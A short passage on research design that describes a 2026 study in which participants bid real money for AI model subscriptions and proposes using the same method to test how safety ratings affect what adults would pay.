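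Participants should also have something at stake. In *PRISM-X* (2026), people talked to four AI models and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each. The researchers picked one model at random and sold it to the participant at cost price if the bid was high enough, so participants did best by bidding what the subscription was worth to them. A study of safety ratings could use the same method with real assistants and their actual ratings, varying only whether participants saw the rating before bidding. Researchers could not ethically invent reassuring ratings for real products, or give a teenager an assistant that the researchers believed was dangerous, so the real-money part would have to be limited to adults choosing for themselves.
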